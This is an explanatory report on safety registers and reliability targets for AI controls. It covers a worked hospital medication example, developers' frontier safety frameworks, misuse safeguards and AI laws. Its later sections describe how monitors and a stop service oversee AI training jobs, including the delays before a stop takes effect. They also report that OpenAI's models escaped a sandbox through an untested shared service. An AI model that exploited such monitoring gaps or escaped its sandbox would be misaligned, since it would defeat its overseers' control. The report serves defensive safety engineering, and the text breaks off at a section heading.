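Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, recommend safety margins and varied filters partly because developers often lack the data to calculate probabilities. They also suggest switching the system to a safe state, such as human intervention, when something unusual happens. That would deal with the cloud outage in the table if the assistant stopped answering whenever a filter was unavailable. They don't measure how much these methods reduce failures.

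A developer can add a margin to the reliability targets by assuming a value for β. If the two chatbot filters need a joint PFD of 0.0025 and β may be as high as 0.2, each filter needs a PFD of about 0.012 instead of 0.05. The developer would have to make each filter about four times as reliable, or show through joint tests that β is lower.

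## What would a register for a deployed AI system contain?

To apply a margin for shared failures, an organisation needs to list its controls and their targets in one place. Suppose a hospital wants a register for an AI assistant that reads patients' notes and drafts medication orders. This hospital is busier than the one in the earlier prescription example and sets a much stricter limit. The numbers are illustrative.

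### From the outcome to the target

The unacceptable outcome is that a lethal dose reaches a patient because of a draft. Doctors place 200,000 orders a year through the assistant, and one draft in 1,000 is dangerous, which here means that the dose would kill the patient. The controls therefore face 200 demands a year. The hospital tolerates 0.0001 deaths a year from this cause, or one in 10,000 years, so the combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) can be no higher than

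0.0001 / 200 = 0.0000005

or one miss in two million dangerous drafts.

The limit of 0.0001 has to come from outside the calculation. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, suggest basing such limits on an existing system, on safety standards or on the views of people who know the setting well. In an example from Habli and colleagues, a satellite that detects wildfires may raise false alarms no more often than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. The hospital could similarly count the lethal doses in orders that doctors write unaided, and it might find that 0.0001 is far stricter than its present practice.

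The hospital has three controls:

- A coded dose limit, which is an ordinary program, blocks any dose above the patient's maximum. Its PFD is 0.001.
- A learned checker, which is a trained model, compares each draft with the patient's notes and holds any that look dangerous. Its PFD is 0.05.
- A pharmacist reviews every remaining draft, with a PFD of 0.1.

If they fail independently, the expected number of deaths is

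200 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

which is ten times the limit. If the pharmacist misses half of the dangerous drafts that the checker misses, the last figure becomes 0.5 and the result is 0.005, or 50 times the limit.

An estimate of one half is in line with some experiments on trained professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *From model failure to system harm* cites a trial with a smaller effect, in which biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. A pharmacist who sees only that the checker raised no objection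 may also feel less pressure than a radiologist who sees a wrong answer. The hospital can reasonably use 0.5 until it has its own measurements.

### Four ways to close the gap

Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, a tenfold improvement in any one of them lowers the estimate to 0.0001 deaths a year if the controls fail independently, or to 0.0005 if the pharmacist misses half of what the checker misses. The options differ in what the hospital would have to show and what it would give up.

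| Change | New figure | What the hospital must show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer dangerous drafts | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 drafts in a row without a lethal dose | The remaining errors may be harder to spot |
| Better coded limit | PFD of 0.0001 | 29,956 lethal test drafts in a row, all blocked | The test drafts may not resemble real ones |
| Narrower drug list | 20 demands a year | The excluded drugs cause 90% of the lethal drafts | Doctors write those orders without the assistant |
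| Slower rollout | 20,000 orders a year | The number of orders stays below the cap | The risk from each order stays the same |

The first two changes need the same number of tests because both claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A computer can generate lethal drafts to test the coded limit, and the right answer to each is known in advance, so running them at one a second takes a little over eight hours. Waiting for that many real demands would take 150 years. Testing the assistant takes much more work because an expert has to judge every draft, and the count restarts with each new model version. If the new version mostly removes crude mistakes, the checker and the pharmacist will also miss a larger share of the remaining errors, so deaths will fall by less than a factor of ten.

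If the hospital excludes insulin and strong opioids from the list, doctors will still prescribe them and make mistakes, so the hospital should compare the doctors' error rate with the system's before it claims an improvement. The exclusion is at least easy to enforce, because a program can reject a draft by its drug code.

A slower rollout needs the least evidence. It lowers the expected number of deaths by exposing fewer patients, but a patient on the first ward faces the same risk from each order as before.

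None of these changes is enough alone if the pharmacist misses half of what the checker misses. Any two of them would lower the estimate to 0.00005, half the limit, if their effects multiply. A hospital might therefore start with a short drug list and a tenth of its orders, then expand as test results come in.

### Why volume makes the targets severe

The petrol tank's automatic shut-off faced a demand about once in nine years and needed a PFD of 0.0009. The hospital's controls face one about every 44 hours. Even if the hospital tolerated harm as often as the tank's owner does, its controls would need a combined PFD almost 1,800 times lower than the shut-off's. In general,

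required PFD = tolerable frequency / (uses per year × share that are dangerous)

| Orders per year | Demands per year | Combined PFD needed for 0.0001 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.000005 |
| 200,000 | 200 | 0.0000005 |
| 20 million | 20,000 | 0.000000005 |

The last row shows the requirement for the assistant's maker if 100 such hospitals used the assistant and shared a single limit. If each hospital had its own limit of 0.0001, the required PFD would stay at 0.0000005 and the expected total would be 0.01 deaths a year.

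Separate limits can be justified because using the system in more hospitals also benefits more patients, and the orders doctors write unaided would also have caused more deaths across that many hospitals. The argument for a shared limit is that all 100 hospitals run the same model, so one bad update could cause deaths in many of them in the same week. A yearly average for each hospital would not show that risk. A maker could reasonably keep separate limits for ordinary errors and add a shared one for faults that reach every site.

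High volume provides more evidence, but mostly about the first control. If the hospital runs its controls one after another, the coded limit receives 200 dangerous drafts a year and passes 0.2 of them to the checker, or one every five years. The pharmacist sees one a century. Nobody could measure the pharmacist's miss rate from that, or expect a pharmacist to stay alert for something that may never happen in a career. The hospital can learn more by running the checker on drafts the coded limit has already blocked, and by hiding test drafts in the pharmacist's ordinary work.

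### Three sample entries

The entries below assume that the hospital has done both.

| Field | Coded dose limit | Learned checker | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Block any dose above the patient's maximum | Hold drafts that look dangerous given the notes | Approve or reject every remaining draft |
| PFD entered | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 for drafts that the checker missed |
| Performance standard | Ward staff cannot override a block | Verdict within 10 seconds; no verdict counts as a hold | Compare the dose with weight and kidney results; at most 25 drafts an hour |
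| Version | Program 4.2, rules file 118 and local settings | Model 2.3, its prompt and its alarm threshold | Review procedure 7 |
| Operating range | Adults; 600 listed drugs; standard units | Adult wards; notes in English; the same 600 drugs | Trained hospital pharmacists with access to the full notes |
| Test set | 2,995 lethal drafts, none missed | 400 lethal drafts new to the developers, 12 missed | The 12 drafts that the checker missed, 2 missed again |
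| Shared dependencies | Drug database; recorded weight | Drug database; recorded weight | Recorded weight; sees that the checker passed the draft |
| Owner | Head of pharmacy software | Clinical AI lead | Chief pharmacist |
| Fallback | Assistant stops; doctors write orders themselves | Assistant stops; doctors write orders themselves | Drafts wait; doctors write urgent orders themselves |

The checker missed 3% of its test drafts, but the hospital enters 5% to allow for luck.

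The pharmacists' figure comes only from the 12 lethal drafts that the checker missed. The pharmacists missed 2 of them, which supports a PFD of 0.5 at 95% confidence. Catching all 12 would have supported only 0.22. To support a claim of 0.1, they would have to catch 29 such drafts without missing any. Because the checker misses 3% of lethal drafts, the hospital would need about 970 lethal drafts to get those 29.

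The hospital could also try to make the pharmacist less dependent on the checker. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which AI advice misled trainee teachers less easily if they made their own judgement before seeing it. Pharmacists could record a decision before they learn that the checker has passed the draft. The effect may differ for experienced staff who do the task all day, so the hospital should repeat the joint test before it changes the 0.5.

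### How far off could these numbers be?

Published measurements suggest that a real hospital could be far from all three figures. Even the coded limit, which looks like the safest of them, depends on how the hospital sets it up. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) tested Medi-Span, a commercial drug database with built-in screening rules. With every alert switched on, as the maker ships it, the product flagged all the potentially fatal orders in a standard test. Hospitals using it with their own settings flagged an average of 81.2% in 2018, with individual hospitals ranging from 0 to 100%.

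An average of 81.2% corresponds to a PFD of about 0.19. If the imaginary hospital's limit were that weak and the pharmacist missed half of what the checker missed, the estimate would rise from 0.005 to 0.94 deaths a year. The data are old, and hospitals' overall scores rose each year from 2017 to 2019. Two of the five authors worked for the product's maker. But the finding about settings is plausible, because the brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in hospitals' overall scores.

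For this reason, the version field includes local settings, and the hospital has to test its own installation. The standard test would not be enough, because it uses only 10 to 14 imaginary patients, and demonstrating a PFD of 0.001 takes 2,995 tests without a failure. It also counts any warning the prescriber receives as a pass. The sample entry requires a block because a prescriber can dismiss a warning.

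Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, measured something close to the other two controls. Two junior pharmacists at a Chinese hospital reviewed 213 prescriptions, 62 of which senior colleagues had judged faulty. The pharmacists missed 45% of the faulty prescriptions when working alone and 2% with a language model's help. The model by itself flagged all 62.

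The formula for failure-free tests gives a PFD of 0.047 for 62 detections in a row, close to the 0.05 in the register. But only 11 of the prescriptions had a wrong dose, and 11 detections support a PFD no lower than 0.24. The study also doesn't show how pharmacists behave when the model misses a fault, because the model missed none. Most of the faults were drugs that did not suit the diagnosis. A lethal dose should be easier to notice, so the pharmacists' 45% may be too pessimistic for that kind of fault.

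The model also flagged 15 of the 151 acceptable prescriptions. At that rate, the imaginary hospital's checker would hold nearly 20,000 acceptable drafts a year, or about 54 a day. Staff might start to release held drafts without reading them, and patients might wait too long for medicine they need. A delayed dose can also kill, so the hospital would have to analyse delays separately.

Other studies found weaker performance. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists working with a model did better than either alone but still found only 61% of 91 prescribing errors. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* compared four AI models on children's prescriptions. Accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four were right in both test languages on only 23 of 60 prescriptions. Because accuracy varies this much between models,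 a hospital that replaces the model in its checker can't keep the old PFD.

### Supporting items

The register should also include items that the three controls depend on, even if those items never stop a dangerous draft themselves. The most important is the drug database. Suppose wrong maximum doses in the database account for the coded limit's entire PFD of 0.001, and the checker reads the same values. The checker will then pass every dangerous draft that the coded limit misses. Even if the pharmacist works independently, the estimate becomes 200 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.02 deaths a year, which is 200 times the limit on deaths. The database needs its own owner, a second person to check each change, and a version number that appears in the other entries.

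The link between a draft and the database can also fail. Liu and colleagues matched each drug by its code and gave the model the relevant parts of the official package insert. This cut the share of prescriptions on which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. If a code had no match, the system alerted the pharmacist that the model was working without the reference text. The imaginary hospital could enter the same rule in its register as a fallback, or stop the draft.

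The patient's recorded weight affects all three controls. If a nurse enters pounds as kilograms, the program will calculate too high a maximum, and the checker and the pharmacist will assess the dose using the same wrong weight. A bedside scale that sends its reading directly to the record would prevent this mistake. The permission setting that prevents the assistant from issuing active orders also needs an entry in the register, as in the earlier example.

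To collect the evidence, the hospital should log each draft, the checker's verdict, the pharmacist's decision, and the versions of the model and database in use. Without these records it could not count demands, and after an overdose it could not establish which control had failed. The log should include drafts that doctors abandon or rewrite, because otherwise a lethal dose that a doctor corrects would not be counted as a demand.

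### When no credible number exists

The hospital will have some items for which it can't defend any PFD. It has three honest choices for each, and the register should record why the hospital chose the one it did.

The hospital might ask the assistant to check its own drafts before submitting them. If nobody has measured how often this check catches a lethal dose, it gets no credit. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is recorded as 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged. The assistant's training to avoid overdoses also gets no separate credit, because the rate of one dangerous draft in 1,000 already includes any benefit from that training.

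An entry may claim less reliability than the test results support. Suppose the coded limit passes 300,000 simulated tests. The formula would support a PFD of about 0.00001, but the hospital might still enter 0.0001 because it doubts that the simulated drafts include every kind of real mistake. British nuclear regulators cap claims for computer-based safety systems at the same figure. The entry should also state what evidence would justify a lower PFD, or the cap may remain after the reason for it is gone.

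**Some requirements are qualitative.** Logging has no PFD because no dose depends on it at the moment of a demand. The hospital can still require that staff be able to reconstruct any order within an hour, and test this with a drill. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, a supplement to AMLAS, uses the term "soft constraints" for properties such as trust and interpretability, whose criteria may be largely qualitative. It warns that people define these terms differently, and advises engineers, clinicians and safety specialists to agree on definitions early. Requiring the checker to be "interpretable" is too vague for a register, but an auditor can check whether it displays the sentence in the notes that caused a hold.

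An item with only a qualitative requirement counts as a PFD of 1 in the calculation. If the hospital could not defend a number for either the checker or the pharmacist, the estimate would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 deaths a year, or 2,000 times the limit on deaths. With the coded limit capped at 0.0001 and no other credit, the hospital could accept only one demand a year, or 1,000 orders.

A pharmacist obviously prevents some deaths, even if nobody has measured how many. That is a good reason to keep the pharmacist and to list the review with an owner and a training requirement. It does not justify a less strict rule, because it does not show whether to use a PFD of 0.1 or 0.5, and the estimate depends on that choice.

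### Published templates for learned components

AMLAS, from the University of York, guides developers through a safety case for one learned component. It has six stages, from setting the component's safety requirements to deploying it, and produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency brake. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, instead lists 44 objectives in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B, 2022). They cover the computation, the system around it and the complete product, and developers choose how to meet them.

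| Register field | AMLAS | SCSC-153B |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Derive the component's requirements from the system's hazards | Define and satisfy functional requirements |
| Reliability target | Set measures such as a minimum accuracy; take acceptable risk from the wider safety process | Assign a criticality level, which determines the effort |
| Version | Repeat the deployment stage for each update | Test each variant |
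| Operating range | Describe the environment and monitor the assumptions in use | Establish performance boundaries and comply with them |
| Test set | Keep verification independent of development | Verify with appropriate coverage |
| Shared dependencies | Consider redundancy and human oversight when setting requirements | Tolerate failures in the systems that supply inputs |
| Fallback | Predict wrong outputs and plan the system's response | Tolerate incorrect outputs |

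Either document would help the hospital fill in the column for the learned checker. AMLAS is especially useful for two fields. It asks developers to log the wrong outputs they expect, so that the rest of the system can compensate for them. It also allows lighter requirements for a learned component if a conventional one provides backup, which supports the hospital's decision to require only 0.05 of the checker. When developers rely on human oversight, AMLAS asks them to account for automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine recommends, which supports entering 0.5 for the pharmacist.

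Neither template would produce the figure of 0.0000005. AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the system's safety requirements as an input. The criticality levels in SCSC-153B affect how much evidence a developer gathers for each objective, but they don't remove any objectives. The Safety Critical Systems Club also advises developers to document plausible techniques they decided not to use and why. The hospital could do this in its entries for controls without a credible number, for example by explaining why it never tested the assistant's self-check.

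Both templates have had limited use on systems like this one. The Club does not yet consider its objectives proven through use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS mainly concerns traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. If the hospital's checker were a language model, its developers would have to decide for themselves what counts as a representative test set of free-text inputs.

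The hospital's clinical AI lead owns the checker's entry, but the sample entries don't show that another company may have built the model and may be the only one able to change it. The health-care supplement calls for the maker and the hospital to agree on who monitors the model, who manages changes, and what backup is ready if its performance declines. The hospital could add a contract term requiring the maker to give notice before updating the model, since after an unannounced update the test results in the register would be for a version no longer in use.

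## How close do developers' safety documents and AI laws come to a register?

The hospital's entry for its learned checker depends partly on what the checker's maker will disclose, such as how it tested the model and which kinds of misuse its safeguards resist. The largest AI developers already publish some of this in policies called frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models.

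The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. At a summit in Seoul the next year, companies promised to publish such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve had done so and six others had not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, identifies features the policies share, such as timetables for evaluations and conditions for halting development.

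A register has to list the controls that the safety argument relies on, link each to the outcomes it prevents, set a reliability target, give evidence that the control meets it, name an owner and a schedule of checks, and specify what happens when the control fails.

### The developers' own documents

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development too.

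For such a model, OpenAI's staff prepare a safeguards report that matches each way severe harm could occur with the safeguards against it, describes how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. This comes close to a register for one model. The framework's list of safeguards is much weaker as a register, because OpenAI presents it as illustrative and says it doesn't cover everything the company would use for a given launch. Nobody can apply the removal test to these examples, because no safety argument relies on them yet.

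"Sufficiently minimize" also doesn't set a reliability target. Suppose that, without a filter, misuse of a model would cause a severe harm once in ten years. If the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, the filter needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001. If the tolerable frequency is once in a million years, it needs a PFD of 0.00001. Two developers could both claim to have sufficiently minimized the risk with filters whose PFDs differ by a factor of 100.

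OpenAI's descriptions of its released models are more concrete. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for that model: trained refusals, screening of answers as the model writes them, review of risky requests by a more capable model, and monitoring for misuse across accounts. It does not identify which of these controls the safety argument needs.

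OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly fills that gap. During training, OpenAI depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes (isolated environments in which models run) because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment, its disposition to act as people intend. Once people are using the model, alignment and system-level controls become more important. An analyst could start a register from this account, but would still have to find out which sandbox and which monitor each argument relies on.

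Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, from May 2025, called for several layers of defence against misuse of the company's more dangerous models, an analysis of likely attacks, tests by people trying to break the safeguards, and quick repair of any weakness. It also made one senior officer responsible for the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3, which puts more weight on published risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. A risk report is better suited than a general policy to holding evidence about the safeguards now in force.

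However, version 3 weakened the answer to the last test. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, less careful ones might take the lead. This may be true, but the response to an inadequate control now depends on how far along competitors are. The tank's register has no such condition and requires deliveries to stop whenever the shut-off is out of service.

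The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets critical capability levels. When a model reaches a level set for misuse, staff develop safeguards and a safety case, and a company body must find the case adequate before general release. The framework gives examples of safeguards but leaves the selection to the safety case. Stelling and colleagues note that the framework relies heavily on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

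### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is more specific. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

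Several of the guidelines would fit in a register. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model, and test every service the model could touch during training. OpenAI's models escaped through an untested shared service in July, so the testing rule for services fills a gap in the list of dependencies. The guidelines also include storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and running live monitors with high recall.

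Recall is the share of real problems that a monitor catches. A monitor with 99% recall on a realistic set of problems misses 1% of them, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.01. OpenAI could therefore turn "high recall" into a reliability target by choosing a number and describing the test set.

OpenAI's guidelines are stronger on responsibility. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. Staff should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs have gone, such as into another model's training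 data, so that they can undo the effects.

The table compares these documents. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not help the hospital with a model already in use.

| Test | OpenAI's framework, 2025 | OpenAI's training guidelines, 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists relied-on controls | Examples only | Recommended practices | Types of control | Examples only |
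| Links them to outcomes | In a separate report on each model | To unsafe actions during training | Through an analysis of likely attacks | In a separate safety case |
| Sets reliability targets | No | "High recall" and alert deadlines, but no failure rates | No | No |
| Gives evidence | In the separate report | Calls for attack tests | Calls for attack tests | In the safety case |
| Names owners and checks | People who make decisions, not an owner for each control | Senior managers for each run | One officer for the whole policy | A review body |
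| Action on failure | Development halts if no standard exists for Critical safeguards | Run pauses if nobody acknowledges an alert | Pause or restrict the model; version 3 weakened this | Mostly discretionary |

None of the four policies assigns a PFD to a control. The separate reports and safety cases could contain one, but the policies do not require it. OpenAI's framework may change, since the company planned in August 2026 to combine its training and deployment safeguards in an update, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

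### An entry for a stop button

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), an account of one OpenAI control, already covers several of a register's fields. The control is Control Room, a service OpenAI introduced in November 2026 that can stop research jobs from using its models. A job that runs AI agents must have an approved safety case and receives an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a monitor or researcher orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job.

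| Register field | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Function | Deny model output to a job after an order to stop |
| Performance standard | No more output after 35 seconds |
| Operating range | OpenAI's research systems; products for customers use other shutdown tools |
| Dependencies | A cache that stores recent permissions causes the delay |
| Action when out of service | Refuse every request |

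OpenAI has filled only some of a register's fields. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts led to a stop. The 35 seconds is a limit on speed, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how often an order to stop might fail.

The responders' 30-minute limit also covers only the last part of the response. Under OpenAI's August rules, it starts after a monitoring system raises an alert, which is meant to happen within 30 minutes of the system first detecting a concern. If both steps took the full time, the job would run for about an hour before anyone ordered a stop. A register entry for the whole function, from detection to stop, would need to include that hour.

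The August rules do specify what the monitors cover, which a register must also include. Help Net Security reports that the monitors cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by the more capable Astra models. One detector reads the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. This adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

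### A scorecard for twelve companies

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each of the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The median company scored 18% overall. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

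| | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Risk treatment covers the safeguards, including measures against misuse after deployment, security against theft of the model, and checks that the safeguards still work. Reliability targets would appear under risk analysis, which has the lowest peer ceiling. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, so an analyst could not derive a target probability of failure on demand (PFD) from their frameworks.

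The criteria include something close to a reliability target. A "key risk indicator" measures danger, and a "key control indicator" measures whether a safeguard works. The company should set paired thresholds for the two in advance. To use invented figures, if a model helps more than 10% of novices complete a step in making a weapon, its filter must stop at least 99% of test attacks. If the company cannot reach the control threshold, it should pause. It has to justify each pair with a risk model, much as a PFD is justified with the accident-frequency equation.

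These scores measure companies' written commitments. A company with an excellent private register would score badly if its public framework did not mention the practices behind it, and a company that broke its promises could score well. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without sharing the results it had promised in its framework. The criteria also cover only whether a company has a process, not how good the process is.

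The choice of evidence affects the rankings too. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it looked at more than the frameworks. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check whether its involvement affected the result.

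The assessment is most persuasive when it identifies specific gaps. Companies often promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them, so outsiders can't tell in advance whether they would be adequate. Most companies also keep discretion over major decisions such as a pause. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2, so they don't show whether version 3 is better or worse.

### Templates for safeguards against misuse

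The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 guidance on misuse safeguards is a more practical starting point. In the first of its five steps, a developer states which outcomes are unacceptable, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. The developer then describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after deployment and justifies its overall conclusion. The safeguards include maintenance measures that keep the others effective, similar to the management measures at a nuclear fuel plant.

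Following these steps would produce most of a register's fields, but the guidance does not require the developer to divide a failure budget among the controls. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a 2025 paper by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, attempts a calculation for the safeguards as a whole, in which testers measure the effort needed to defeat them. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would discourage and how much harm the rest could do with the model's help.

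Suppose 100 people a year try to build a dangerous weapon, and an unprotected model would raise each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The model would add 100 × 0.0009 = 0.09 successful attempts a year. If the safeguards take so long to defeat that 90 people stop trying to use the model, it adds 10 × 0.0009 = 0.009. The safeguards reduce the added risk tenfold, as a control with a PFD of 0.1 would, even though they don't stop any of the ten people who persist.

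This method can convert expert effort into an estimate of risk, which jailbreak times alone can't provide. The weakest input is the share of people who would give up, because nobody can test it on real weapon-builders. That share may also fall sharply when someone publishes a working jailbreak, so the paper calls for the developer to keep updating the estimate during deployment. In a register, the developer could record the estimate alongside a rule for when to act, such as shutting off risky features if testers can defeat the safeguards in less than an hour.

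### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, writing from the field of safety assurance, argue that work on AI safety cases has adopted the method's name without enough of its substance. Much of this work starts with a finished model and tests it for dangerous behaviour before release. An aircraft engine's safety case rests on decisions made throughout design and manufacture as well as on final tests, and it remains in use until the engine is retired.

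This means some register entries should exist before the model does. For example, a developer might filter certain weapons-related material out of the training data. If the safety argument relies on this, the filter is a safety-relied-on control, and no test of the finished chatbot will show whether someone switched it off for one dataset.

The paper also criticises arguments that cite a test result in support of a claim without explaining why the result supports it. For example, a developer might claim that a model poses no new risk of cyberattack because it failed a hacking test. The developer would still need to argue that the test resembles real attacks and that the model performed as well as it could.

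Feakins and colleagues think developers' published evaluations and system cards, which report each model's risks, could provide material for a hazard log. They also suggest that developers' capability levels could play a similar role to safety integrity levels (SILs). But a SIL sets the reliability a control needs, while a capability level identifies a model dangerous enough to need stronger controls. To make them equivalent, someone would have to assign a failure rate to the controls at each capability level.

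That step is difficult because AI has few agreed standards from which to derive requirements for individual controls. Feakins and colleagues consider this one of the greatest obstacles, and expect many quantitative methods to struggle with general-purpose models. In their own example, an argument about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, they organise controls by stage of development, which could serve as an outline for a register, but they do not calculate how reliable each control must be.

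Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that must produce a convincing argument may well stop looking for evidence once it has one. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. A register could help if it records failed tests and rejected controls as well as successes, but it can become paperwork if nobody uses it to make decisions.

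### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to a reliability target in its rules for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to identify risks, adopt measures against them and judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, which a provider may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. The technical documentation must describe the risk management system and human oversight, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

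A provider could meet these duties with a register, but the Act does not require one. Its thresholds apply to tests of the system, so a provider need not show how much each filter or reviewer contributes. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

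Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. The report must describe all the safety measures in place and their limitations, justify accepting the remaining risk, and identify foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is similar to a register's dependencies field.

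California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how they apply safeguards and decide whether these are adequate, but the law lets them choose the level of detail. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

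| Test | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists relied-on controls | Describes risk measures and human oversight | Describes all safety measures | Describes the company's approach |
| Links them to outcomes | To each identified risk | To each systemic risk | To catastrophic risk in general |
| Sets reliability targets | Thresholds for testing the system | Measurable risk levels with safety margins | No |
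| Gives evidence | Signed test reports | Evaluation results and a justification | Published summaries of assessments |
| Names owners and checks | Duties of management and staff | Responsibilities at each level of the company | Internal governance arrangements |
| Action on failure | Correct, withdraw or disable an unsafe system | Conditions that would undermine the justification; incident response | Process for responding to critical incidents |

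OpenAI has already adapted its documents to these laws. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models it has released and some internal risks from models that evade oversight. The company calls its older framework the foundation, and says that its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the EU reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. A register could use the same triggers for retesting a control.

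California's law can also discourage companies from making detailed commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Regulators can prove a violation more easily if the company promised a filter with a miss rate below 1% than if it promised "appropriate safeguards". Stelling and colleagues regard this exposure to fines as the purpose of accountability, but companies still have an incentive to be vague unless the law also sets a minimum level of detail.

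### The case against fixed lists and numbers

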